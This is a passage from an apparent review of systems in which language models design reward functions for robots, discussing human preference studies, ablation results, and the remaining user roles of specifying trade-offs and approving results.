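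People also compared videos of ROOT's robots with those of the other methods on three tasks: crawling like a crab, creeping like a spider and cantering. Leaving out cases where they saw no clear difference, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The low end is barely above chance. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or what they knew about robots. On the crab and spider tasks, viewers preferred ROOT although other methods scored higher on leg coordination, so they were responding to something that measure did not capture.

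ROOT's average accuracy on these three tasks fell from 51% to 11% without its record of earlier attempts, and to 2% without the video criticism as well. Some of the difference may be luck. Cardenoso and Caarls found that results vary a great deal from one search to the next, but Sadikoglu and colleagues report the spread across repeated tests of one finished policy, not across repeated searches. They also didn't remove the video criticism on its own, which would have shown how much it adds to the full system.

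### What is left for the user

In these systems, the language model chooses the features, writes the code and sets the first weights. Trial runs replace the calculations that P25 and most of the other experts skipped. A person or a judging model describes what looks wrong, and the model that wrote the reward works out which part to change.

The user still has to say what matters, including things that seem too obvious to mention. A model can guess many of these, and EARS uses a discussion between a stakeholder and a facilitator to find objectives that the user did not list. But a model can only guess how a particular person weighs illness against lockdown, or a slow trip against a bumpy one. The EARS results suggest that writing more about these trade-offs helps less than answering specific questions.

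The user's other remaining job is to approve the result, and an interface could help with this by showing much more than a video. The BIRD team recommends giving model judges the quantities that are hard to see in video, such as a robot's speed, and people need them just as much. A lay user would have learned more from a caption under the itch-scratching clip, giving the peak force and the level at which force starts to hurt, than from rewatching the clip.

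BIRD's small study gives little support for saving people's time by asking them to recheck only the clips they were unsure about. Ratings were off by an average of about 0.19 when people had high confidence, 0.32 when they had medium confidence and 0.27 when they had low confidence, and the differences were well within the margin of error.

We can mostly only guess how well lay people would do these jobs. Xie and colleagues commented on their own robots, a formula or a language model answered EARS's questions, and BIRD's raters were its authors. The people who typed corrections to FLEX come closer to lay users, but they had a target path to match. A fair test would give untrained people a task they care about, let them describe it in their own words, and measure what the robot does in situations they never saw on video.
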